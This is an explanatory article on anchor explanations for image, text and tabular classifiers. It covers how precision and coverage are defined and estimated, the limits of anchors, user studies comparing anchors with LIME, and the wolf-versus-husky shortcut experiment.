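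Choosing between corrected networks was also hard. In most settings, the validation set had only two pictures from each rare group, so accuracy on that group could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a network that got both right by luck could score higher than a better one.

All the methods except counterfactual distillation also require labels showing which pictures contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by grouping explanations of the network's predictions. This worked almost perfectly for the backgrounds in Squares, but for the watermark, only 20% of the smallest group's labels were correct in one case, and for gender it produced no usable labels. With labels found this way, RR-ClArC lowered the follicle classifier's score from 72.5% to 68.8%.

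## How an anchor explanation is computed

An *anchor* is a set of input parts that, when held fixed, almost always preserves a classifier's label even if the rest of the input changes. For a photograph labelled "dog", the anchor might be the muzzle and an ear. If it included a patch of lawn, that would be evidence that the lawn helps preserve the label.

Ribeiro and colleagues first described anchors in a 2016 workshop paper, where they explained why Inception v3 had labelled a photograph "zebra". They divided the photograph into *superpixels*, small connected regions of similar pixels treated as single units, and searched for a few that would preserve the label. When they kept these and covered the rest with a random picture, the network still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time. The prediction did not require four legs or a head, so the researchers concluded that the network recognises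 zebras by a very different pattern from the one people use.

The method covers the parts of the image outside the anchor with other pictures. This was expected to give more robust explanations than grey or dark patches, although the resulting images look nothing like real photographs. The YOLOv3 experiment with the mislabelled cat supports this choice, since noise around the cat had an effect that black filling did not.

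### Precision and coverage

The method queries the model on a *perturbation distribution*, D, which is a set of altered inputs with their probabilities. Let x be the original input, z an altered one, f the classifier and A a set of parts of x. The *precision* of A is

prec(A) = E[1(f(z) = f(x))], with z drawn from D(z | A).

D(z | A) contains only the altered inputs that keep A. The term in square brackets is 1 if the altered input gets the original label and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of these inputs that get the original label. *Coverage* is the share of all altered inputs that contain A:

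cov(A) = P(z contains A), with z drawn from D.

In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues call A an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. The complete photograph always passes this test, which makes it a useless explanation, so they look for the anchor with the greatest coverage. They can only estimate precision from samples, so the problem becomes

maximise cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 1 − δ,

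where δ is the accepted risk of error, 0.05 in their experiments. The 2016 version looked for the shortest anchor instead.

For images, the two goals are nearly the same. By default, each superpixel outside the candidate set has a 50% chance of being replaced, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image*, a reference page for the software library Alibi. An anchor of k superpixels then has a coverage of (1/2)ᵏ, which is 12.5% for three superpixels. Coverage here depends on the number of superpixels, not their size, and does not measure how many other photographs the anchor would fit.

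### Building an anchor piece by piece

The search begins by dividing the photograph into superpixels. Fifteen superpixels can form 32,767 non-empty sets, and 40 can form more than a trillion, so testing every set soon becomes impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore start with the empty set and add one superpixel at a time.

To test the muzzle as a candidate, the program keeps the muzzle's pixels, covers the rest with another picture, runs the classifier and records whether the label is still "dog". It repeats this with many altered pictures. Alibi makes the test easier to pass, because it leaves about half of the other superpixels in place each time, and much of the dog may still be visible. It also fills the replaced superpixels with their average colour unless the user supplies other pictures.

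The program tests each superpixel on its own in this way, keeps the best, and then tries adding each of the others to it. This greedy search cannot undo a poor choice. Suppose the muzzle alone has a precision of 0.80 and each ear alone only 0.70, but the two ears together reach 0.96. A search that keeps only the muzzle will never test the two ears on their own.

*Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several candidates of each size, ten in the 2018 paper. Alibi keeps one by default, which makes its search greedy. Once the program has found an anchor, it drops every candidate whose coverage is no greater than the anchor's, because adding parts cannot increase coverage. It stops when no candidates remain and returns the anchor with the greatest coverage.

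Anchors are often long when the model's scores for the possible labels were close. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model placed a man in the higher of two income groups with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change flipped the label, so the anchor needed nine of the twelve facts about him. The search can also return an *empty anchor*. Seldon's guide to anchors explains that the label then stays the same under nearly all alterations, even with no part of the input fixed, which can happen when one class dominates the data.

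### Comparing candidates with few queries

The classifier has to run once for every altered picture, so the method tries to run it on few pictures from poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a gambler tries to find the machine with the best payout in as few plays as possible. Here each candidate set is a machine, each altered picture is a play, and the payout is 1 if the label stays the same.

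The search for the most precise candidate uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013) by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each candidate's precision. In every round, it draws new samples for the candidate with the highest observed precision and for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the first candidate's lower limit. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's precision is within ε of the best. The 2018 paper set ε to 0.1. With a beam of ten, the algorithm separates the ten best candidates from the rest in a similar way.

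Even the best candidate may have a precision below 0.95, in which case it is not an anchor. The program therefore keeps sampling until the candidate's lower limit rises above 0.95 or its upper limit falls below 0.95.

### A worked example

Suppose the candidate is the dog's face, and the classifier still outputs "dog" for 96 of 100 altered pictures. The observed share is above 0.95, but the true precision could be lower. The limits use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true share q fits an observed share p:

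KL(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

For a single candidate, a simple rule treats q as possible if

n × KL(0.96, q) ≤ ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 2.996,

where n is the number of altered pictures. With n = 100, the lowest possible q is about 0.89, so the program cannot yet accept the face as an anchor. To exclude 0.95, n × KL(0.96, 0.95) must exceed 2.996. This divergence is only 0.001127, so it would take about 2,660 altered pictures if the classifier continued to output "dog" for 96% of them.

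The 2016 paper compared candidates using Hoeffding bounds, which are looser for shares this close to 1. Here they would give a lower limit of 0.84 and require about 15,000 altered pictures.

Seldon's code for Alibi uses a more lenient rule, which accepts a candidate if the observed share is at least 0.95 and the lower limit is above 0.90. The table applies the simple bound to both rules.

| Share still labelled "dog" | Pictures needed for a lower limit above 0.95 | Pictures needed for a lower limit above 0.90 |
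|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 29 |
| 99% | 122 | 42 |
| 98% | 247 | 59 |
| 97% | 614 | 82 |
| 96% | 2,659 | 119 |

Alibi's default for images is also δ = 0.1 instead of 0.05, which would make the original 100 pictures sufficient. Two programs could therefore test the same face on the same pictures and give different answers on whether it is an anchor. A "precision 0.96" in Alibi's output is the observed share, and the program has only checked that the true value is probably above 0.90.

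Comparing candidates requires wider limits, because one of many may do well by luck. For 15 superpixels, Alibi replaces 2.996 with at least 14.2, which lowers the face's lower limit to about 0.77. If a patch of lawn had kept the label in 60 of 100 pictures, its upper limit would be about 0.83. The ranges overlap by 0.06, which is less than the tolerance of 0.1, so the program can choose the face over the lawn without more sampling.

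### The cost of all these queries

Ribeiro and colleagues computed each explanation in their 2018 paper in a few seconds to a few minutes. Explaining larger models takes longer. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports an average of 61 seconds per picture for the image classifier YOLOv8 and 513 seconds per film review for the language model Llama 3 8B.

Reusing unfinished anchors from earlier inputs reduced these times to 32 and 59 seconds. The program stores one, with a precision of about 0.8, for each input it has explained. When it receives a similar photograph, the program replaces each superpixel in the stored anchor with the most similar one in the new picture, such as one cat's ear with another's. It then adds superpixels until the anchor reaches the usual precision threshold. For Llama, the faster method lengthened the average anchor from 4.3 to 5.4 words.

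### Anchors for text

In text, the parts are words. Ribeiro and colleagues used the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a sentiment model had labelled "positive". Keeping "not" and "bad" was enough to preserve the label when they changed the other words, so those two words were the anchor. In a sentence labelled "negative", the anchor was "not" and "good".

These examples show why they wanted an alternative to LIME, a *feature attribution* method they had introduced earlier. LIME queries the model on altered inputs and fits a weighted sum to its predictions, which gives each word a weight for or against the label. In the sentence with "bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight. A reader might apply that weight to the sentence with "good", where "not" has the opposite effect. An anchor that requires both "not" and "bad" avoids this mistake because it applies only to sentences that contain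 both words.

The method in the 2018 paper replaces the words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, choosing similar words more often. By default, the published code instead gives each of those words an independent probability of one half of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK" (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022, *A Sea of Words*). Alibi offers both methods and a third, in which a language model predicts replacements from the surrounding words.

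The default code also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that the two are equivalent when each word has an equal chance of being kept. But coverage can also mean the share of real documents that contain the anchor's words. Lopardo and colleagues use that definition for a restaurant review whose anchor, "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. Under random word replacement, any four-word anchor would have a coverage of 1/16, or about 0.06. Coverage figures from different programs are therefore not always comparable.

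Lopardo and colleagues also proved that a word the classifier ignores never appears in the anchor if the program examines every possible set of words and computes each set's precision exactly. The proof covers classifiers that work from weighted word counts. Under these conditions, a random web link in the anchor for a passenger's complaint would show that the classifier responds to the link. In practice, the search only estimates precision from samples, so a word the classifier ignores could occasionally enter an anchor by chance.

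### The beagle on a human body

The best-known image example in the 2018 paper is a photograph that Inception v3 labelled "beagle". The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog, which Ribeiro and colleagues took as evidence that the network used those parts to identify the breed.

They then examined altered pictures that contained the anchor and to which the network still gave a probability above 90% for "beagle". In some, the dog's head appeared on a human body, and in others the dog was under water or in the sky. The researchers concluded that legs, a dog's body and a plausible setting matter less to the network than people would expect. They called the pictures "admittedly bizarre" and the perturbation distribution quite unrealistic.

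The pictures are good evidence that the anchor's parts are enough for a confident prediction in very different surroundings. Like the sufficient pixel subsets on CIFAR-10, they do not show that the network ignores everything else, such as the legs, in a normal photograph. The researchers displayed only pictures with a probability above 90%, so they left out any with a lower probability.

The result suggests that pasting a toaster beside this beagle would probably not change the label, since the label stayed the same under much larger changes. But precision is an average over the altered pictures. With a precision of 0.95, one in twenty of them gets a different label, and a picture with a toaster could be one of these, especially if the other pictures contained few household objects.

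### Simulated users

Explanations should help people predict what a model will do with new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues first tested this with simulated users and three datasets about people: whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a released prisoner is arrested again, and whether a borrower repays a loan. An anchor here is a set of conditions, such as living in the United States, being married and working more than 45 hours a week, which was the anchor for one person with a high predicted income. To test an anchor, the program keeps the person's values for the features in it and takes the other values from another row of the data.

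The simulated user sees the explanation of one prediction and applies it to a separate test set. Precision is the share of the user's predictions that are correct, and coverage is the share of cases for which the user makes a prediction. With an anchor, the user makes predictions only for people who meet its conditions. LIME doesn't specify such conditions, so the researchers simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applies the weights to everyone. The selective user makes a prediction only when the weights give a probability above a threshold, which the researchers chose so that this user's precision would match that of the anchors.

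| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, selective LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
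| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The precision columns make anchors look better than they are, because the naive LIME user gives an answer for everyone, while the anchor user gives one for at most 28.6% of people. At equal precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine rows and anchors in four. However, choosing LIME's thresholds, which ranged from 67% to 91%, required the test answers. A real user would not have those, but can see an anchor's conditions from the start.

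A single anchor explains little of a model's behaviour, but a well-chosen group can explain much more. For boosted trees predicting re-arrest, one random anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible reached about 50%.

### The study with 26 people

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted the output of the income and re-arrest models on ten new cases before seeing any explanation, and on ten more after seeing one explanation and then two. They did the same for a system that answers questions about pictures, with one explanation and 20 questions for each of two pictures. The researchers asked the students to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

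| Task | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchors | Seconds per prediction, LIME | Seconds per prediction, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, one explanation | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
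| Re-arrest, two explanations | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Without explanations, precision ranged from 54.8% to 83.1%. Anchors gave much higher precision than LIME in four of the six comparisons. LIME was slightly ahead in the other two, with 89.9% against 87.4% after two explanations of the income model and 98.1% against 97.8% after one explanation of the re-arrest model. The students were faster with anchors every time, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

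The students also answered fewer questions with anchors than with LIME in every comparison. Multiplying precision by coverage gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases they predicted correctly. For one explanation of the income model, this is 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, and LIME is also ahead in the other five comparisons. Anchors mainly helped the students avoid wrong predictions. That is useful when a wrong prediction is worse than an "I don't know", but it does not mean that the students understood more of the model's behaviour.

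### Later tests with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed this advantage by requiring participants to answer every question, so they could not gain precision by skipping difficult cases. The model was right on half the test cases and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true label did not help. Participants also studied the same examples first without explanations and then with them, so that better results would come from the explanations rather than from seeing more examples.

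In 39 tests with 32 students, anchors raised accuracy by 1.7 points on film reviews and 5.0 points on the income data. Both gains were well within the margin of error of about nine points either way. LIME raised accuracy by 1.0 point on the reviews and 11.3 points on the income data. The 11.3-point gain was the only statistically significant one for either method in these two tasks. The study was too small to establish that LIME is better than anchors.

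In one example, the anchor for a positive review was the word "bittersweet", and participants had to predict the model's output after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. The anchor no longer applied, so it did not help them. An anchor is a sufficient condition for the label, so losing it does not imply that the label will change, although it did in this case.

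Anchors came last in a larger comparison of how well people understand a model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed each of 438 people one of six kinds of display explaining a model that favoured men when recommending loans. Most of the participants had no expertise in machine learning. The average comprehension score was 41.2 with LIME and 23.0 with anchors.

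The questions partly explain this gap. Participants had to say what the model would decide, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the decision towards "yes" or "no". LIME shows the size and direction of each feature's effect, while people who see an anchor have to infer them. A question about which facts are enough to determine the decision would have suited anchors better.

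People who saw anchors also perceived less bias in the model than people who saw LIME explanations (average scores of 11.9 and 14.2) and trusted it slightly more. However, sex did affect this model's recommendations, and an anchor can omit an unwanted influence like this if other features are enough to keep the label the same in nearly all the altered cases.

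## What an anchor explanation can leave out

Suppose the anchor for the photograph of the dog is the dog's face, with a precision of at least 0.95. This precision is an average over only the kinds of altered picture that the program samples.

### A toaster in one overlay out of a thousand

Suppose the program covers everything except the face with random photographs, and 0.1% of these show a toaster. That is roughly the share to expect if the photographs come evenly from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Suppose also that the classifier outputs "toaster" every time one appears. If p is the precision on all the other overlays, the overall precision is

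0.999 × p + 0.001 × 0 = p − 0.001p.

The toasters lower precision by at most 0.001, for instance from 0.970 to 0.969. Unless its precision was already within 0.001 of the threshold, the face still passes as an anchor, even though the classifier fails on every overlay that shows a toaster. An anchor therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is robust to a particular object. Even if one overlay in twenty showed a toaster, precision would still be 0.95 as long as nothing else changed the label.

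The program is also unlikely to find the problem, because the chance that 100 altered pictures include at least one toaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If Alibi uses its default fill of average colours, no toaster ever appears.

The best fix is to test toasters directly by keeping the face and adding a toaster to every altered picture. Precision is then the share of toaster pictures that keep the label, which is zero in this example. If a classifier kept the label every time, 59 such pictures would be enough to put the lower limit on its precision above 0.95, by the simple bound used earlier. This test only works if someone already suspects toasters. Alibi can help somewhat because it stores examples in which the anchor was present but the label changed, according to Seldon's guide to anchors. These examples can suggest which objects to test next, but only objects the program happened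 to sample.

### Searching for a single counterexample

Since an average can hide exceptions, some researchers search for them directly. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted trees into logical formulas and used a solver to search for any input that satisfies an anchor but gets a different label. In one example, a model labelled a pit viper "reptile", and the anchor was the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labelled it "amphibian".

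*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports how often the solver found such counterexamples on five datasets, including the three kinds of data that Ribeiro and colleagues had used for their simulated users. It found a counterexample for 80.5% of the anchors on the income data and 99.4% on the re-arrest data, but only 3.0% on the loan data. On the other two datasets, the figures were 84.4% and 99.7%.

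This is a much stricter test than anchors are designed to pass. A single exception makes an anchor "incorrect", even if its precision is 0.999. The solver may also use combinations that never occur, such as a husband whose recorded sex is female, as Marques-Silva concedes, although the toad is a real entry in the data. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated the check with rules extracted from the data to exclude impossible inputs. Anchors were then mostly more than 60% correct, compared with more than 80% for SHAP, a feature attribution method, and more than 40% for LIME.

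Solvers can also produce explanations with no exceptions. For the pit viper, Ignatiev and colleagues' program returned six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies every possible input that meets all six as a reptile. This explanation has two more conditions than the anchor, and computing it requires access to the model's internal structure, whereas an anchor search needs only the model's outputs. Marques-Silva noted in 2023 that these methods still scaled poorly to neural networks.

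*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, reports that anchors are still widely used as a baseline. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) compares them with its own method.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of labels on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. They proved that an anchor with a precision below 1 is never informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. For any finite list of inputs, such a tree can put each input in its own tiny region, give it any label, and still match the anchor's stated precision. By analogy, a precision of 0.95 is compatible with any label for the one picture with a toaster in it.

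Anchors become informative if their precision is exactly 1 or if the tree's depth is limited. The proofs cover tables of data rather than photographs, and they concern what an anchor rules out with certainty. An anchor can still make it very likely that a randomly altered picture keeps its label. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may be good enough for exploring data or debugging code, and object mainly to their use in legal and safety-critical settings. As a remedy, they propose supplying more information with the explanation, such as how stable the model is.

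### What fills the rest of the picture

Precision depends on how the program fills the parts it removes. Average colour is the simplest fill, but it changes some regions very little. A patch of lawn becomes plain green, so a classifier that relies on green may keep its label, and the lawn will seem unimportant. Filling with other photographs changes the surroundings much more, but it also creates hard edges and impossible scenes, such as the beagle's head on a human body. A classifier's response to these may not reflect how it treats ordinary photographs.

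Ribeiro and colleagues warned that their image overlays gave some insight but "cannot be used for comparison of explanations across images". If the anchor has two superpixels for one dog and five for another, the classifier did not necessarily need less evidence for the first. The program may have divided the first photograph into larger pieces, or the overlays may have conflicted less with the dog in it.

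The fill can greatly affect an anchor's precision. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) computed anchors for a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s, with the usual precision threshold of 0.95. When the researchers kept each anchor's pixels and drew the rest from a statistical model of such digits, precision was much lower than 0.95. To fix this, they used the statistical model to choose the pixels as well, which usually gave high precision under that model. This took an average of 347 seconds per explanation on 16 parallel threads, compared with 454 seconds for anchors.

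Tests on tabular data found similar problems. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran the anchor program under two distributions, one based on the data and the other making all values equally likely. Neither distribution gave explanations that were both short and precise, and the anchors often included features the tree had not used for that input. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) used a constraint solver to search for rules instead, and these had lower precision error than anchors on every benchmark.

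The most ambitious fix for photographs is to generate the missing parts. *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) does this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to turn lists of random numbers into pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The program starts with a random list and adjusts it until the generated picture closely matches the anchor's pixels. It then pastes the original anchor onto that picture. Different starting lists give different pictures around the same anchor.

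David and colleagues compared this with random overlays on ten handwritten digits, each divided into 15 segments, with three runs per digit.

| Fill | Minutes per explanation | Precision | Segments in the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 0.08 | 0.982 | 4.2 |
| Generated, basic search | 34.87 | | |
| Generated, with a change to the generator's normalisation | 4.46 | 0.987 | 1.87 |
| Generated, with a network that suggests starting lists | 1.62 | 0.993 | 1.63 |

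Even the fastest version took about 20 times as long as random overlays, not counting the time to train the generator. The researchers also tested a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, and most anchors covered the mouth and lower face. They did not get the method to work on ImageNet, because the best ImageNet generators produced pictures of one chosen class at a time.

The smaller anchors may not be an improvement. If the anchor is a curve that occurs only in the digit 2, the generator draws the rest of a 2 around it, and the classifier may then output "2" because of the added parts. David and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the explanation, since a segment may qualify as an anchor only because it is correlated with others that affect the output.

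A generator trained on photographs in which lawns usually come with dogs might draw a dog on any lawn it has to complete. The lawn would then be an anchor for "dog" even if the classifier ignored grass. Such a generator would also rarely draw a toaster beside a dog. Realistic fills are suited to predicting what the classifier does with likely pictures, while unrealistic ones are better at separating features that normally occur together. Running the search with both kinds would show whether an anchor depends on the kind of fill.

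### Enough to keep the label, but perhaps not needed

A picture can contain several sets of parts, each sufficient to keep the label. Marques-Silva defines three terms for the strict case, in which the label must never change. A feature is *necessary* if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, *relevant* if it belongs to at least one, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none.

Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" whenever it finds a dog's face, and also whenever it finds a dog's body on a lawn. In a photograph with all three, the face alone is a minimal sufficient set, and so is the body with the lawn. Neither the face nor the lawn is necessary, but both are relevant. The search selects the set with greater coverage, so if each of the three is one superpixel, it returns the face and omits the lawn.

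In a second photograph, the dog has turned its head away. Now the body and the lawn are both necessary, so moving this dog to a beach would change the label. The face anchor for the first photograph was correct, but it did not reveal this dependence on the lawn or show that the face was the only part that could guarantee the label. Jiang and colleagues found many minimal sets per picture, so real networks probably have more alternatives than this one.

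One response is to look for *contrastive explanations*, minimal sets of features that can flip the label if they change while the rest stays the same. The first photograph has two such sets, the face with the body and the face with the lawn. Marques-Silva notes that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. A complete list of either kind would therefore include the lawn, but such lists are hard to compute for large neural networks.

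An easier check is to cover the face and run the anchor search again. In this example, the search would return the body and the lawn. Anchors for other photographs, especially ones that hide the dog's face, could reveal the same dependence.

### Words that drop out of text anchors

Text anchors allow exact calculations that can't be done for photographs. For each word outside the anchor, the published code randomly picks how many copies of the text will have that word replaced, then randomly picks which copies. Lopardo and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin to decide whether to replace each of these words, so the precision of any anchor for a simple classifier can be calculated with elementary probability.

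An exhaustive search for anchors provably leaves out words the classifier ignores. Removing such a word from an anchor shortens it without changing its precision, because the classifier does not respond to the word. The search selects the shortest set of words that meets the precision threshold, so it would never choose the longer anchor.

The published program does not examine every set, and it can break this rule. Lopardo and colleagues gave a classifier a weight of zero for the word "indie" and ran the program 100 times with its default settings. The word still appeared in four anchors. They suspect that shortcuts in the search are the cause. An exhaustive search avoids the problem in theory, but it took more than 24 hours on one set of longer reviews.

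When a classifier is confident, many different short anchors pass the threshold, so the choice of words is more random. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors with the words that their theory predicted for a simple classifier. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two sets. On restaurant reviews, overlap averaged 0.69 overall and 0.82 where the classifier's probability was below 0.75. On film reviews, the figures were 0.32 and 0.59. A simple safeguard would be to repeat the search and distrust words that rarely reappear.

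Anchors can also omit words that the classifier needs. Suppose it labels a review "positive" only if both "great" and "food" are present, and the review contains "great" once and "food" five times. Each occurrence outside the anchor is kept with probability 1/2, so the probability that all five occurrences of "food" are removed is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

| Words held fixed | Probability that both words are still present |
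|---|---|
| None | 1/2 × 31/32 ≈ 0.48 |
| One occurrence of "food" | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| "Great" | 31/32 ≈ 0.97 |
| "Great" and one occurrence of "food" | 1 |

"Great" alone passes the 0.95 threshold, so the shortest anchor omits "food", although the rule requires it. If "food" occurred four times, the precision of "great" alone would be 15/16, or about 0.94, and the anchor would need both words. A fifth occurrence therefore removes "food" from the explanation, even though the classifier is the same.

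Lopardo and colleagues observed this in the published program too, with a rule that required "very" and "good". When they increased the occurrences of "very" from four to five, the word usually dropped out of the anchor. With a stricter threshold of 0.99, a word still drops out, but at seven occurrences instead of five. A better fix is to replace all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does. In the example, "food" would then remain half the time, so "great" alone would have a precision of 0.5 and the anchor would include both words.

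The same arithmetic could hide a dependence on background in photographs. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" only if it finds a dog's face and at least one patch of grass, and the lawn covers five superpixels. If the program replaces each superpixel with a probability of one half, some grass remains in 31 of 32 altered pictures on average. The face alone then qualifies as an anchor, although the classifier would not output "dog" for a dog on a beach. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this error in 2018 by covering everything outside the anchor in every altered picture.

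Anchors also usually leave out words that count against the label. For classifiers that add up weighted word counts, Lopardo and colleagues showed, using an approximation of precision, that the search tends to select the words that most raise the label's score and leave out those that lower it. In "the food is great but the service is slow", the anchor for "positive" would not include "slow", even if that word had almost changed the label. LIME would give "slow" a negative weight, so the two methods are useful together.

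Neural networks followed a similar pattern. The anchors overlapped substantially with the words to which the output was most sensitive, after an adjustment for how rare each word was. The overlap was about as high in a test on 50 restaurant reviews where a language model suggested replacement words, instead of the unnatural placeholder "UNK", but the search took ten times as long and the anchors were longer.

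### Whether people recognise the parts that remain

If a dog's face is enough for the classifier, a person who sees only the face should perhaps recognise a dog too. Schuessler and Weiß (2019) tested this in *Minimalistic Explanations* with photographs of seven everyday objects. They call any cut-out of the regions that supported a label an "anchor". LIME, rather than the anchor algorithm, selected the regions that had led Inception v3 to its label, and four volunteers marked the regions they considered most important. The researchers cut out both sets of regions and smoothed the edges so that the outlines would not reveal whether LIME or a volunteer had chosen them.

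Twenty people took part, and 15 returned their questionnaires. Participants identified the object in 75.64% of cases when the cut-out explained a correct label and 18.52% when it explained a wrong one. Both figures combine hand-made and machine-made cut-outs, so they do not show whether people explain pictures better than LIME does. The researchers reported only significant results, which did not include a difference in recognition between the two kinds of cut-out.

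People did trust the hand-made cut-outs more, giving them an average rating of 3.83, compared with 2.99 for the others. That is a difference of about 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 79%. The ratings for correct and wrong labels, 3.89 and 2.17, do differ by 79%, so the figure in the abstract probably comes from that comparison.

The study is only a pilot, with seven objects and 15 sets of answers. It suggests that people can sometimes name an object from a few connected regions, whereas they could rarely name the class from Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels. But a recognisable cut-out does not prove that the classifier uses the region as a person would. The classifier might respond to the fur on the dog's face and ignore the arrangement of the eyes and muzzle.

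The volunteers often circled overlapping regions and explained that the parts mattered because of how they fitted together. One person who mistook a bottle opener for a key circled almost the whole object for that reason. A list of regions cannot express this relationship. Schuessler and Weiß propose letting people uncover more of the picture until they recognise the object, which would show what a cut-out lacked. A comparable test for the classifier would be to rearrange the parts of an anchor and see whether the label stays the same.

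## How explanations have revealed shortcuts

Explanation methods have exposed several shortcuts that accuracy on ordinary test sets had not revealed. In some cases the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so the cases where nobody knew about it beforehand are better evidence that the methods are useful.

### How LIME fits a weighted sum

LIME, the feature attribution method that anchors were meant to improve on, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For the photograph of the dog, it works as follows:

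1. The program divides the picture into superpixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, greying out a random selection of superpixels in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "dog".
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original picture and σ controls how fast the weight falls. Copies close to the original therefore count most.
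5. It fits a weighted sum to the recorded probabilities, using at most K superpixels. Each gets a coefficient for how much its presence raises or lowers the probability.

The last step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where π(z) is the weight of copy z, f(z) is the classifier's probability and g(z) is the value of the fitted sum. To choose the K superpixels, the program uses Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

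Suppose an image has only two superpixels, the dog's face and the lawn, and all copies of the image count equally. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when both are visible, 0.6 with only the face, 0.5 with only the lawn and 0.1 with neither. The face adds 0.4 when the lawn is visible and 0.5 when it is not, so its coefficient is the average, 0.45. The lawn's coefficient, calculated the same way, is 0.35, a clear sign that the classifier relies on grass.

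A sum fits less well if the classifier needs both parts. If the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise, each part gets a coefficient of 0.4, and the sum is wrong by 0.2 for every copy of the image. The explanation still shows that the classifier uses the lawn, but not that neither part raises the probability by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the size of this error along with the explanation. They also mention a shortcut that superpixels cannot express, in which a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro".

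For a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, the Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32%, "acoustic guitar" 24% and "Labrador" 21%. LIME explains each label separately, and its explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. Both kinds of guitar have a fretboard, so the error is understandable.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether LIME helps people notice a shortcut. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

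The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow labelled "husky" and a husky on snow labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

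| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

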